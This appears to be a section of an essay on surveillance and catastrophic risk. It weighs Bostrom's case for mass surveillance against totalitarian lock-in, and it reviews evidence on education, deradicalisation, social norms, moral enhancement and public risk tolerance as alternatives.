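*Lock-in* is a state of affairs, such as a dictatorship, that nobody can reverse. The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known argument about it in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Totalitarian regimes have been good at surviving opposition from below, he argues, but they have had two weaknesses. One is succession, as when Stalin's and Mao's successors relaxed the terror. The other is the outside world, which can defeat such a regime in war or show its people and leaders that life is better elsewhere.

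Caplan thought technology could remove the first weakness, for example if medicine greatly extended a dictator's life or better surveillance allowed a regime to find and exclude potential reformers. A world government could remove the second. East Germany shows how much an outside world matters. Lichter and colleagues report that about 2.7 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, left between 1949 and 1961, until the regime built the Berlin Wall to stop them. Under a totalitarian world government, people would have nowhere to go. But dense surveillance is not enough for lock-in, since the East German regime collapsed in 1989 with its informers still in place.

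Bostrom accepts much of this. He says a world government could be a single point of failure. If a sufficiently bad ideology or interest group captured it, the rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative, and political progress could end. His two remedies are in tension with this worry, because he wants global governance to deal with states that refuse to watch their citizens, and the existence of states that can refuse is one of the main protections against a bad regime becoming permanent.

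Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of lock-in, with a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting for a thousand years or more. That is about 0.005% a year. In the earlier example of 10,000 people able to destroy civilisation, the risk from individuals was 0.1% a year. If the two disasters are equally bad, a surveillance system that removed all of that risk would have to make lock-in about 20 times more likely before the harm cancelled the benefit.

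I don't think this should reassure supporters of surveillance. Both figures are guesses, and Caplan's covers many futures in which nobody builds a worldwide surveillance system. There is also a good case that lock-in is worse, because civilisation might recover from devastation as Bostrom defines it, whereas lock-in is permanent by definition. If lock-in is ten times as bad, tripling its likelihood is enough to cancel the benefit.

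Bostrom's main reply is that a careful system built in calm times could pre-empt a crude one built in a panic. He adds that even if the early system raised the risk of totalitarianism somewhat, protection from Type-1 threats might be worth it.

The reply depends on three probabilities. Suppose a crisis has a 30% chance of leading to a crude system, and a crude system has a 20% chance of becoming tyrannical. Waiting then carries a 6% risk of tyranny, so building early lowers the risk only if the careful system has less than a 6% chance of ending in tyranny. If a crisis is less likely, the careful system has to be safer still.

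The United States started its mass collection of phone records soon after the September 11 attacks, which fits Bostrom's fear of systems built in a panic. There is less evidence for the assumption that a government would not extend a carefully designed system in a later crisis. In China, police bought more surveillance technology after unrest, and in Iran the government used tools it had built up over 15 years against protesters. Neither country designed its system with the safeguards Bostrom wants, so these cases don't directly test his proposal, but they suggest that in a crisis, governments expand the surveillance they already have.

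## Whether education and norms can reduce the number of people willing to do great harm

If governments tend to expand surveillance in a crisis, having fewer attackers to look for would help. Many critics of the pessimistic claim start by arguing that if schooling, social norms or perhaps even medicine can change what people want, a society can be safe with less control. Bostrom disagrees, at least for Type-1 vulnerabilities.

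### Why halving the number of attackers might achieve little

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because he is uncertain how destructive a black-ball technology would be. It might let an average person kill a million people, ten million, or everyone alive, and he treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is therefore just as uncertain. If one is enough, reducing the number of attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 would not prevent the devastation.

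Bostrom doesn't show a calculation, but the following reconstruction produces his figures. Suppose the number of attackers needed lies somewhere in a range of k powers of ten, and each power of ten is equally likely (a *log-uniform* distribution). Suppose also that the residual sits at the top of that range, so that there are currently enough attackers in every case. Halving the residual then prevents devastation only if the number needed is more than half the current residual. On a logarithmic scale, a halving covers 0.30 of one power of ten, so

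share of risk removed ≈ 0.30 ÷ k

This is 10% if k is 3 and 5% if k is 6. Putting the residual at the top of the range is reasonable, because a technology counts as a Type-1 vulnerability only if the existing residual makes devastation extremely likely.

If the residual is 8,000 people and the minimum is one attacker, k is about 3.9, and halving the residual removes about 8% of the risk. To remove half of the risk, education would have to reduce the residual to about 90 people.

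*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* gives a very different answer. In Sotos's model, halving people's willingness to attack halves the yearly risk. The answers differ because Sotos assumes that one attack is always enough to end a civilisation but that attacks are rare, so a civilisation can survive for a long time by luck. In the reconstruction, everyone in the residual attacks, and the outcome depends only on whether there are enough of them to end the civilisation.

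The two answers are easier to reconcile if they apply to different periods. In the earlier example of 10,000 able people, halving everyone's willingness to attack cuts the chance of ruin over a century from 9.5% to 4.9%, but over 10,000 years only from 99.995% to 99.3%. Reducing willingness therefore delays ruin, which is very valuable if a defence arrives in the meantime but nearly worthless if none ever does. Sotos also mentions an extreme case, closer to Bostrom's worry, in which the expected survival time drops to zero because at least one able person is certain to attack.

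### The same objection applies to the police

Bostrom raises this objection against changing people's motives, but it applies equally to intercepting attackers. If the police stop a random half of all attackers, the number who get through falls by half, as it would if education had halved the number of people willing to do great harm. On the reconstruction, either change removes only 5% to 10% of the risk.

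| Share of attackers removed, by any means | Risk removed if k = 3 | Risk removed if k = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 90% | 33% | 17% |
| 99% | 67% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 100% | 50% |

So the calculation is an argument against any measure that is far from perfect. Bostrom prefers surveillance because he thinks it could become almost perfect, and he doubts that anything short of re-engineering human nature worldwide could control motives as completely. He may be right about motives, but the evidence discussed earlier gives little reason to expect surveillance to reach 99.9% either.

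The first of Ćirković's two replies is that deradicalisation would be immensely helpful even if some people remained willing to do great harm, because it would provide more time. Bostrom has little reason to object, since he also values delay when he discusses slowing down dangerous research.

Ćirković also replies that even a Type-1 attack probably needs some minimum number of people, who have to coordinate. If devastation always took at least 100 attackers, halving a residual of 8,000 willing people would remove about 16% of the risk instead of 8%. The need to coordinate could matter much more, because if five willing people had to find one another, halving the residual would cut the number of possible five-person teams by a factor of about 32. But in the easy nukes example, each attacker can destroy a city alone.

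Bostrom also accepts that motives matter more while a technology is new and only a few specialists can use it. If only people in one kind of laboratory could misuse a discovery, screening job applicants more closely could noticeably reduce the risk for the first few years. Screening selects people who already have good motives, and it affects far fewer people than a programme to improve motives across the whole population.

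### What schooling does to crime

There is good evidence that education reduces ordinary crime. *The Effect of Education on Crime* (Lochner and Moretti, 2004) uses changes in American state laws on how long children must stay in school. When a state raised the requirement, the affected teenagers got more schooling for reasons unrelated to their character. This avoids a bias in simple comparisons of people with more and less schooling, since teenagers already drawn to crime may leave school early.

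Lochner and Moretti found that one more year of average schooling reduces men's arrest rates by about 11%. Simpler comparisons, which don't use changes in compulsory schooling laws, suggest that the extra year reduces arrests by almost 30% for murder and assault, 20% for car theft and about 6% for burglary, but has no noticeable effect on arrests for robbery. Arrests for rape went up, which they could not explain.

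*Education and crime*, a later survey by Lochner, describes similar results elsewhere. When Sweden lengthened compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, each extra year made men 7% less likely to be convicted of a crime and 16% less likely to go to prison. The sons of men affected by the reform also had fewer convictions.

It is much less clear that schooling would discourage someone from trying to destroy civilisation. Lochner attributes most of the effect on men to better wages and more work, which give them more to lose. Fear of losing a good salary would probably stop few members of the apocalyptic residual. Education might also make people more patient or change who their friends are, and these effects could matter more. But there is no clear sign that schooling reduces fraud, forgery or embezzlement, perhaps because it also teaches the skills these crimes require. An attack with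 an engineered virus would require far more schooling than forgery does.

If an extra year of schooling reduced attempts at mass destruction by 30%, as it does murders, the yearly risk in Sotos's model would also fall by 30%. Even under this optimistic assumption, the total risk in the reconstruction of Bostrom's argument would fall by only about 3% to 5%.

### Extremists with degrees

Studies of violent extremists are another reason not to expect too much from education. *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?* (Gambetta and Hertog, 2009) lists 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. Of the 284 whose education is known, 69% had been to university or a similar institution. In the Arab world in the 1980s, only about 12% of young people enrolled in higher education. Missing records can't explain the gap, because even if none of the other 120 had any higher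 education, the share would still be 48.5%.

Engineers were the most overrepresented, making up 44% of those whose subject was known, compared with about 18% of male students in the same countries. In a review of Gambetta and Hertog's later book, Cherif (2016) reports nearly identical shares in a larger sample of 497 radicals from Muslim countries.

In an interview with Good Authority, a politics website, Gambetta and Hertog say they think frustrated ambition and personality help explain why engineers are over-represented among extremists. They reject the explanation that terrorist groups recruit engineers to build bombs, because only 15% of the engineers whose role they could identify made bombs, and engineers were no more likely than other graduates to do technical work. Many of these countries produced far more graduates than good jobs, which frustrated graduates' ambitions. The one exception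 is Saudi Arabia, where engineers could easily find work and are not over-represented among extremists. Engineers are also, on average, somewhat more attracted to order and clear answers, which Islamist and far-right movements promise. They are almost absent from violent left-wing groups, whose members often studied law or the humanities.

This evidence doesn't show that university makes people violent. Only a minuscule share of engineers are extremists, and extremist groups may prefer capable recruits. The pattern is also different in the West, where Gambetta and Hertog could confirm higher education for only 12.5% of 265 Islamist extremists. But their work suggests that more schooling without better prospects may not reduce extremism, and that some of the people most able to do harm are also willing to do it. Most of the extremists they studied wanted political power rather than the end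 of civilisation, so the work is only indirect evidence about the apocalyptic residual.

### Changing the minds of extremists

Many governments run programmes for people who already hold extremist views, but there is very little good evidence on whether these programmes work. *Non-Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 studies of programmes for young people. Only one was designed in a way that could show an effect. It compared at-risk young people who attended group sessions with others who also received individual support at home. The odds of joining a violent extremist group were about 80% lower with the extra support, but the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 96%, and the reviewers thought the study had a serious risk of bias.

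*Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence*, an earlier review by Lewis, Marsden and colleagues (2024), covered programmes that tailor support to each person. None of the 47 studies it included could show whether the programmes worked.

*A systematic review of post-2017 research on disengagement and deradicalisation* (Morrison, Silke and colleagues, 2021) is more positive. It concludes that many programmes appear to help and that few participants seem to return to extremism. But a low relapse rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many people would have relapsed anyway, and programme staff often don't collect the data that might settle this. Only about half of them measure participants' progress with standard tools or set criteria, according to *Why do we not have successful deradicalisation programmes?* (Maiberg, 2026).

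Researchers distinguish *deradicalisation*, which changes what a person believes, from *disengagement*, which only gets the person to leave an extremist group. The *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs* draws on 17 evaluations and finds that disengagement was easier to carry out and, on average, more effective. Job training, education and social contact tended to do better than religious instruction or online arguments against extremist ideas. However, most of the evaluations had serious weaknesses.

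Disengagement also intrudes less on people's thoughts than deradicalisation does, so the more effective approach may also be the one that restricts autonomy less. But leaving a group is a much better safeguard when an attack requires a group. Someone who leaves a terrorist cell but still wants to destroy civilisation would remain just as dangerous if one person could easily make a nuclear weapon.

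### Norms that restrain powerful people

Norms can restrain people without changing what they privately want. A scientist who wants to build a terrible weapon may hold back because colleagues would refuse to help, or would call the police.

The most famous example is the *nuclear taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald's term for the widespread belief that using nuclear weapons is unthinkable. No country has used one in war since 1945, even against opponents who could not strike back in kind. Tannenwald thinks moral revulsion is part of the reason. Fear of retaliation, lack of military need and luck may also explain some of the restraint, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

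Survey experiments suggest that the public's commitment to the taboo against using nuclear weapons is shallow. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran and choose between a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers and a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians and probably end the war. About 56% preferred the nuclear strike. When the expected number of civilian deaths rose to two million, about 48% still preferred it.

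The survey result matters for Type-1 vulnerabilities because, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb, the taboo would have to hold among everyone and not just a small number of leaders and officers, as it does now. But approving of a government's act in wartime is very different from wanting to commit mass murder, and people may answer a survey differently from how they would decide in practice.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a clearer failure of norms. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and then secretly built the largest programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the truth in 1992.

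The secrecy suggests that the norm had some force, because the Soviet government evidently thought that violating it openly would have serious consequences. But the treaty had no inspections, so cheating was fairly safe. The programme also shows that a state can recruit thousands of well-educated people to prepare for mass killing without relying on fanatics. Most of them presumably had ordinary motives, such as patriotism, career ambition and the belief that the other side was doing the same. Education aimed at would-be terrorists would not have reached them.

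Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves more successfully. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers seem to have respected the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. This required no surveillance of the public, but conditions were unusually favourable to self-restraint. Few laboratories could do the experiments, many of the scientists knew one another, and they had to give up only months of work rather than a whole field.

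Bostrom is sceptical of scientists' efforts to censor themselves, and describes most of them as half-hearted and ineffectual. When some scientists tried to hold back research on bird flu, the public argument may have drawn more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. But he adds that a completely successful attempt to keep a discovery secret might never appear in the public record, so the known cases could make self-restraint look less effective than it is.

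These examples suggest that norms work best in small communities whose members can see what the others are doing. They protect less well against a government that can hide its work, and least well against a loner who doesn't care what others think.

### Moral enhancement

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups whose members could do only limited harm. People care most about those close to them, think little about the distant future, and hardly feel the difference between a thousand deaths and a million. Technology has made such people extremely powerful, and it is generally easier to do great harm than great good. Persson and Savulescu think moral education is too slow and too weak to fix this mismatch by itself, so they want scientists to look for drugs, genetic changes or other biomedical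 means of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice.

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in a 2008 paper that if anyone develops safe and effective treatments to improve people's moral character, there are strong reasons to make them compulsory, like schooling or fluoride in drinking water, because the people who need them most would be the least likely to choose them.

No such treatment exists, and strengthening a single feeling might not make people less dangerous. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found that the hormone oxytocin made people more generous mainly towards their own group, though other researchers have since questioned many findings about oxytocin. Someone who kills strangers for a cause may already be too loyal to their group.

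Bostrom's objection also applies here. On the reconstruction above, a treatment that worked on 90% of would-be attackers would remove only about 17% to 33% of the risk. It would also have to reach people who would do almost anything to avoid it. A government that wanted to treat everyone would need to know who had refused, so compulsory moral enhancement might require much of the surveillance it was supposed to replace.

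The philosopher John Harris objects that a drug that made wrongdoing impossible would improve people's behaviour but take away their freedom to choose it. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), he argues that there is no virtue in doing what one cannot help doing, and quotes John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes human beings able to stand but "free to fall". He prefers to improve people's reasoning and knowledge, including through ordinary education, and leave the decision to them.

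Persson and Savulescu reply that strong moral motives don't make anyone unfree. Most people couldn't bring themselves to torture a child, and nobody thinks this makes them less free than a sadist. A treatment that gave others the same reluctance would leave them about as free as decent people are.

This is a good answer to the claim that freedom requires a real temptation to do evil. It is less convincing as a defence of compulsion, because how a person came to have a motive matters too. Persson and Savulescu also imagine a "God Machine" that reads everyone's thoughts and changes their intentions whenever they are about to do something terrible. They accept that the machine would take away some freedom, but think that preventing terrible acts might be worth the loss. People would never notice its interventions, but they would be under total surveillance.

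### When shaping motives takes away autonomy

Controlling people's motives can undermine their autonomy without forbidding them anything. Someone who has been conditioned to obey may still be able to go anywhere, keep secrets and vote, but if a government chose what its citizens wanted, their votes would only appear to give them a say in the rules. This is partly why Kaczynski feared propaganda and conditioning so much.

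Every society shapes its members' motives. Parents teach children not to hit each other long before the children can consent, and few people think this makes them less autonomous as adults. Lochner and Moretti's evidence on schooling and crime comes from teenagers whom the law kept in school. They lost some freedom for a year or so, but most probably gained more choices later in life.

One plausible test is whether people would still endorse a motive if they learned how they came to have it. A man who learns that his parents taught him to hate cruelty will usually be grateful. He might feel very differently if he learned that officials had drugged his water to make him trust the government. However, sufficiently thorough conditioning would pass this test, because it would also make people endorse the conditioning.

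So it helps to look at the method too. A teacher who gives reasons leaves students able to disagree, especially if they can also read other books and meet people with other views, unlike a drug or a propaganda campaign that bypasses their judgement. Disagreement also has to be safe. A deradicalisation course is much closer to persuasion if people can leave freely than if refusal means prison, although a court may have good reasons to order it for someone who has already planned an attack. Lewis and colleagues report that practitioners seem to prefer voluntary programmes but find it hard to engage people who don't want to take part.

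It also matters how many of people's beliefs a society tries to shape. Nearly everyone already agrees that people should not want to destroy cities, so teaching this restricts autonomy very little. Programmes against "extremism" can easily extend to unpopular religious or political opinions held by people who would never hurt anyone. These programmes also need somebody to decide who is at risk, which often means that teachers, doctors and social workers pass information to the authorities. Students who know this may stop asking questions that a good teacher would want to answer.

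## Whether a society can learn to live with risk instead of demanding control

Education can also influence the far larger number of people who would never attack anyone but who help decide how much control to demand. Control can grow because the danger grows or because the public becomes less willing to accept danger. If the public's attitude matters much, a society could keep more autonomy by raising its *risk tolerance*, the level of danger it accepts without demanding new restrictions.

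In a study of attitudes during COVID-19, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023), in *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, use a simple model of this choice. A person is willing to give up a particular liberty when

perceived risk > that person's threshold for that liberty

Correcting exaggerated fears lowers the risk people perceive, while teaching them to value a liberty more raises the risk they will accept before demanding control. Correcting fears helps only while they are exaggerated. If a new weapon made them accurate, only a greater willingness to accept risk could hold back the demand for control.

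### How a shock becomes a lasting power

The usual account begins with an event, such as a terrorist attack, that frightens people more than its likelihood warrants. In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that when an outcome stirs strong emotions, people concentrate on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. He describes an experiment in which people said what they would pay to avoid some chance of losing $20 or of getting a painful but harmless electric shock. The median offer to avoid losing $20 rose from $1 at a 1% chance to $18 at a 99% chance, while the median offer to avoid the shock rose only from $7 to $10.

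Sunstein's own experiment gave a less clear result. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. When the risk was ten times larger, the average offer rose by 173% if he described the cancer plainly and by 81% if he described it gruesomely. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant. Both were far below tenfold, so people may be bad at telling small probabilities apart even when they are calm.

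Frightened people then ask the government to act, and officials who expect credit for responding have a reason to act even if the danger is small. Zeckhauser and Sunstein call this "action bias". After anthrax letters killed a few Americans in October 2001, the government spent huge sums on precautions. Sunstein considers the response disproportionate, though he grants that some of it was reasonable because nobody knew how large the threat was.

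The new powers can easily outlast the fear. Sunstein notes that many people buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake and drop it as their memories fade. A household can drop its insurance by not paying the next bill, but a law normally stays in force until legislators repeal it.

A calmer public could not restrain every new police power, because governments can create some without the public demanding them or knowing about them. In *Negative Liberty* (2007), a book about American opinion after September 11, the political scientist Darren Davis points out that many of the new police powers came from executive orders or from rule changes that officials announced quietly.

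Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is an example of a surveillance power that lasted long after the emergency that prompted it. After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised wiretapping without warrants. Congress gave part of that programme a legal basis in 2008 by passing Section 702, and renewed the section several times. It let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. According to *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (McKinney, 2026), this collection routinely included Americans' emails and calls too.

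The authority lapsed on 12 June 2026, almost 25 years after the attacks. Privacy-minded Republicans had helped defeat longer renewals that spring, and Michigan Public (2026) reported that Congress passed two short extensions instead. But Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames the lapse on Donald Trump's attempt to tie renewal to an unrelated voting bill, and warns that it might be temporary. The power lapsed because the law had an expiry date and Congress failed to agree before it arrived, not simply because the public had become more relaxed about terrorism.

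A small model shows why expiry dates matter. Suppose each shock adds *a* new powers, and a share *r* of all existing powers survives until the next shock. The number in force just after a shock then approaches

*a* ÷ (1 − *r*)

If a government gains ten powers after each shock, and half of all its powers survive until the next one, the total levels off at 20. If 90% survive, it levels off at 100, and if all survive, it grows forever. Greater tolerance of risk reduces the number of powers added after each shock, while expiry dates and repeals reduce the share that survive. Repeated shocks therefore need not destroy autonomy, but a society that never removes old powers will keep losing it even if each new law is modest.

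### How far tolerance moves

People already tolerate some risks much more readily than others. The engineer Chauncey Starr compared death rates across activities in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He estimated that, for a similar benefit, people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those that others impose on them.

Starr assumed that people accept whatever risks they live with, although they may not know about them or have any alternative. Otway and Cohen (1975) note in *Revealed Preferences* that surveys are another way to find out which risks people accept. Psychologists who used surveys found that dread and unfamiliarity make a risk seem worse. Terrorism is imposed on its victims, and people dread it, so it is probably among the hardest dangers to teach people to tolerate.

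Even so, many Americans still valued their civil liberties after September 11. *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (Davis and Silver, 2004) used a national survey that began about two months after the attacks. Davis reports that 55% of Americans put civil liberties ahead of security when asked in the abstract. Answers to specific questions varied widely, and fewer than 1% of respondents chose security every time. About two-thirds sided with liberty on wiretapping, but 54% favoured national identity cards and 72% were willing to judge people guilty by association.

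Davis and Silver found that people who felt more threatened supported civil liberties less, but that this depended on their trust in government. Among people with little trust, fear of another attack made hardly any difference. People who were worried and always trusted the federal government chose liberty only about half the time.

COVID-19 produced a much stronger willingness to give up rights. Alsan and colleagues collected about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries. Early in the pandemic, an average of 77% of people were willing to sacrifice some of their rights, with national figures ranging from 42% in Japan to 83% in China. Responses to the same virus therefore varied widely, though Japan also had few deaths at that stage.

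Tolerance can also change within a country. In 2011, an AP-NORC poll found that 47% of Americans favoured letting the government read emails between people abroad without a warrant, and 30% opposed it. By 2021, 27% favoured it and 46% opposed it. Fear of terrorism had hardly changed. *Knowing is Half the Battle* (Krause, Gustafson and colleagues, 2022) cites Gallup polls in which, from 2001 to 2020, nearly half of Americans worried that they or a relative would become a victim.

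If fear stayed the same while support for surveillance fell, the level of fear at which people accept surveillance presumably rose. But people may have become less trusting rather than more willing to live with danger. According to a review published by the Independent Institute, trust in the authorities rose above 60% after the attacks and fell to about 30% by late 2004. Distrust protects liberty when it leads people to oppose useless wiretaps, but it may also lead them to reject useful measures such as vaccines.

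### Teaching people about risk

In 2002 Sunstein saw no evidence that any strategy for calming people down would succeed. He thought the best one might be to change the subject, because even reassurance makes people picture the danger. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart reached a similar conclusion in a 2018 paper for the Cato Institute: "If people want to be afraid, it seems, nothing will stop them."

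Later experiments give more reason for hope. Krause and colleagues ran four studies in which people learned about terrorism and rated the threat on a seven-point scale. In one, students had tried to enrol in a university course on terrorism, and randomly assigned registration times largely decided who got a place. Students who took the course lowered their rating of the threat to the United States by 1.28 points compared with those on the waiting list. This study had only 58 students. In a larger one, covering 28 classes at 11 universities, the drop was just 0.17 points.

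A ten-minute video lowered the rating by 1.39 points, about eight times as much as the courses in the larger study. Krause and colleagues attribute the difference to a weaker contrast between groups in the larger study, where some of the comparison classes at the 11 universities also touched on terrorism. The video's effect was still visible a week later, but a law can remain in force for years.

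*Putting Terror in Its Place* (Silverman, Kent and Gelpi, 2022) tested whether statistics about risk change Americans' views of terrorism. According to Peace Science Digest's *Facts Change Americans’ Beliefs About the Actual Risks of Terrorism*, all 1,250 participants read an alarming story about an attack, and some also learned how the risk of terrorism compares with other risks. An American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack is about 1 in 3.5 million, against 1 in 950,000 for drowning in a bathtub and 1 in 8,000 for car accidents. The share who saw terrorism as an important national priority fell by ten percentage points, and the change lasted at least two weeks. An endorsement from a politician or a senior officer halved the effect.

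These results don't quite contradict Sunstein. He doubted that stressing a low probability would work by itself, but he cited research in which a trusted, neutral source reduced fear by comparing the risk with familiar ones. In another experiment, reported in *When Data Do Not Matter* (Kearns, Betus and Lemieux, 2021), many people updated their views after reading facts about terrorism, and trust in science was the only factor examined that was related to the change.

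Very few trials have tested whether such teaching changes support for actual restrictions. Krause and colleagues measured only how large people thought the threat was, and Silverman and colleagues measured how high a priority people gave it. In Davis's survey, people who were very concerned about another attack chose liberty on 53% of the questions, and those somewhat concerned chose it on 61%. If a course moved someone from the first group to the second, and if the concern itself caused the difference, their support for liberty would rise by about eight percentage points.

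The pandemic studies did measure support for restrictions, and they show that information can increase it. Alsan and colleagues gave half the participants in one survey information about what would happen if the virus spread unchecked, including photographs of overwhelmed hospitals. They estimate that the resulting worry made people 16 percentage points more willing to give up their own rights and 22 points more willing to download a contact-tracing app. People who learn that a danger is worse than they thought will reasonably want more protection, so teaching people accurately about risk doesn't always make them favour liberty.

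In a second trial, *The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic*, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues instead told some of 8,206 people in five Western democracies how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain the virus. Those people became less willing to sacrifice rights. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that education can limit the demand for control, though the information did not increase support for democratic procedures in general.

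Governments can also reassure people by acting effectively. LSE's *People feel safer when they see effective counterterrorism policies in action* (2018) argues that people feel more secure when they believe the government is reducing terrorists' ability to do harm, whereas colour-coded warnings after September 11 made Americans more nervous but no more vigilant. A few well-aimed measures might therefore prevent demand for many broad ones. However, officials may choose measures that look effective over ones that prevent harm.

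### The case for accepting some danger

Whether people *can* tolerate more danger is a separate matter from whether they should. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), Mueller and Stewart applied a standard cost-benefit test to counterterrorism. A measure breaks even when

attacks per year that would otherwise succeed = yearly cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of the risk removed)

They estimated the extra American spending on homeland security since 2001 at about $75 billion a year and assumed that this spending removed 45% of the risk. The first row of the table gives their result for an attack like the failed car bombing in Times Square in 2010. The other rows apply the same formula to larger attacks. The last row uses Bostrom's definition of devastation and values each life at $1 million, far less than American agencies do.

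| Attack | Loss | How often attacks would otherwise have to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Car bomb in Times Square | $100 million | 1,667 times a year |
| An attack like September 11 | $200 billion | once every 14 months |
| The death of 15% of humanity | $1.2 quadrillion | once every 7,200 years |

The test is devastating for spending aimed at ordinary terrorism, because nobody thinks Americans would otherwise suffer more than four car bombings a day. It gives almost the opposite advice about catastrophes. Even Bostrom's panopticon, at $1.1 trillion a year, would break even at a yearly chance of devastation of about 0.2% if it removed 45% of the risk. (A loss of $1.2 quadrillion is more than all the wealth in the world, so the exact figure should not be taken too seriously.)

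That calculation assigns no value to lost freedom. One could add such a value, but the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubts that we should think in terms of "balancing" liberty against security. In *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003), he objects that the people who lose liberty are often not the people who gain safety. If the police detain members of an unpopular minority, the majority may feel safer without losing any liberty itself. He adds that civil liberties exist partly to protect people from the state, and that a greater threat from terrorists does not make the state less dangerous. He also wants evidence that a restriction will work, since giving up liberty does not guarantee more security.

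The surveys fit Waldron's first objection. Davis found that Black Americans chose liberty on 67% of the questions and white Americans on 58%. Alsan and colleagues found that people with less money or education were less willing to sacrifice rights in every country they studied. People who expect new powers to harm them seem to want those powers less.

Defenders of tolerance often point to road traffic, which kills about 1.2 million people worldwide every year, yet hardly anyone proposes to ban cars. But drivers put up with licences, breath tests and speed cameras, so society tolerates this risk while also controlling it heavily. People may also accept too many road deaths. *Risk Within Reason*, by Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi, argues that society overreacts to vivid but improbable risks such as terrorism and does too little about cars and diet.

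Road deaths are also unusually predictable. Crashes happen more or less independently, so a country that loses 3,000 people one year will not lose 30 million the next. Terrorism is much less regular. Silverman and colleagues report that 3,129 Americans died in terrorist attacks at home between September 11, 2001 and the end of 2018, and 2,889 of them, or 92%, died on the first day. An average can reassure people about car bombs, but it is little guide to a kind of attack that hasn't happened yet. On Mueller's side of the debate, *A False Sense of Insecurity* (*Regulation*, 2004) concedes that the picture could change if terrorists became able to kill masses of people routinely, though it considers this very unlikely.

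### Why ruin is different

People easily miss how small risks add up. Sunstein cites a study in which 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt if the chance of dying on each trip was 0.00000025. Over 50,000 trips, roughly a lifetime's driving, the chance of dying comes to more than 1%.

A constant yearly risk of ruin adds up in the same way, as it does in Sotos's model.

| Yearly chance of ruin | Within 50 years | Within a century | Within 1,000 years |
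|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1% |

Traffic deaths also accumulate, but a society can survive them indefinitely. If ruin means that everyone dies, a 0.1% chance of it each year amounts to about 8 million expected deaths a year, nearly seven times as many as on the roads. That figure excludes the people who would have been born later.

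A society that tolerates too many road deaths can learn this from experience and lower the speed limit, but if it tolerates too great a risk of ruin, it cannot correct the mistake afterwards. People's instincts might not warn them in time either. Sunstein observes that people often treat a risk below some level as zero, and in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) he describes both neglect and panic as dangers. The public may need to become *less* tolerant of the risk of a catastrophe that nobody has ever seen.

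Sunstein accepts that when nobody can estimate the odds, it may be reasonable to follow the *maximin* rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin does not clearly favour control, because the worst outcome of worldwide surveillance is a permanent dictatorship. Applying the rule means deciding whether that is worse than the irreversible disaster surveillance is meant to prevent, and people disagree about this. Sunstein makes a similar criticism of the precautionary principle, the principle of avoiding activities that might cause serious harm. When both acting and not acting might cause such harm, the principle forbids both.

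### Who may accept the risk

A society that accepts a risk of ruin also endangers people who voted against it, other countries and future generations. Its choice is therefore more like storing dynamite in a block of flats than climbing a dangerous mountain. A mountaineer may accept a high chance of death because the life at stake is the mountaineer's own, but someone who stores dynamite near neighbours can't justify the risk in the same way.

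Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, because it would rule out driving, which endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a weaker condition, under which people may expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Traffic roughly meets this condition where most people benefit from transport and share the dangers. A society that tolerates a risk of ruin might meet it for its own citizens, who get freedom in return. It is much harder to see what people in a distant country gain if they bear the risk without sharing that freedom.

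Future people can't vote, and the voters who decide for them have less at stake. If the risk of civilisation being destroyed is 0.1% a year, a person with 50 years left to live faces about a 5% chance that this happens in their lifetime, and might sensibly accept it to avoid constant surveillance. If every generation makes the same choice, the chance that civilisation is destroyed within a thousand years is 63%. But future people would also inherit a surveillance system without consenting to it. If they survive without one, they may be glad that their ancestors kept them free.

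Accepting such a risk is easier to justify for a limited time. Tolerating 0.1% a year for 20 years, while researchers develop a vaccine or a better defence, adds up to about 2%. That is still a serious gamble with other people's lives, and it makes sense only if the defence is likely to arrive and the society will use the time to build it.

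## Spreading out the power to watch, defend and decide

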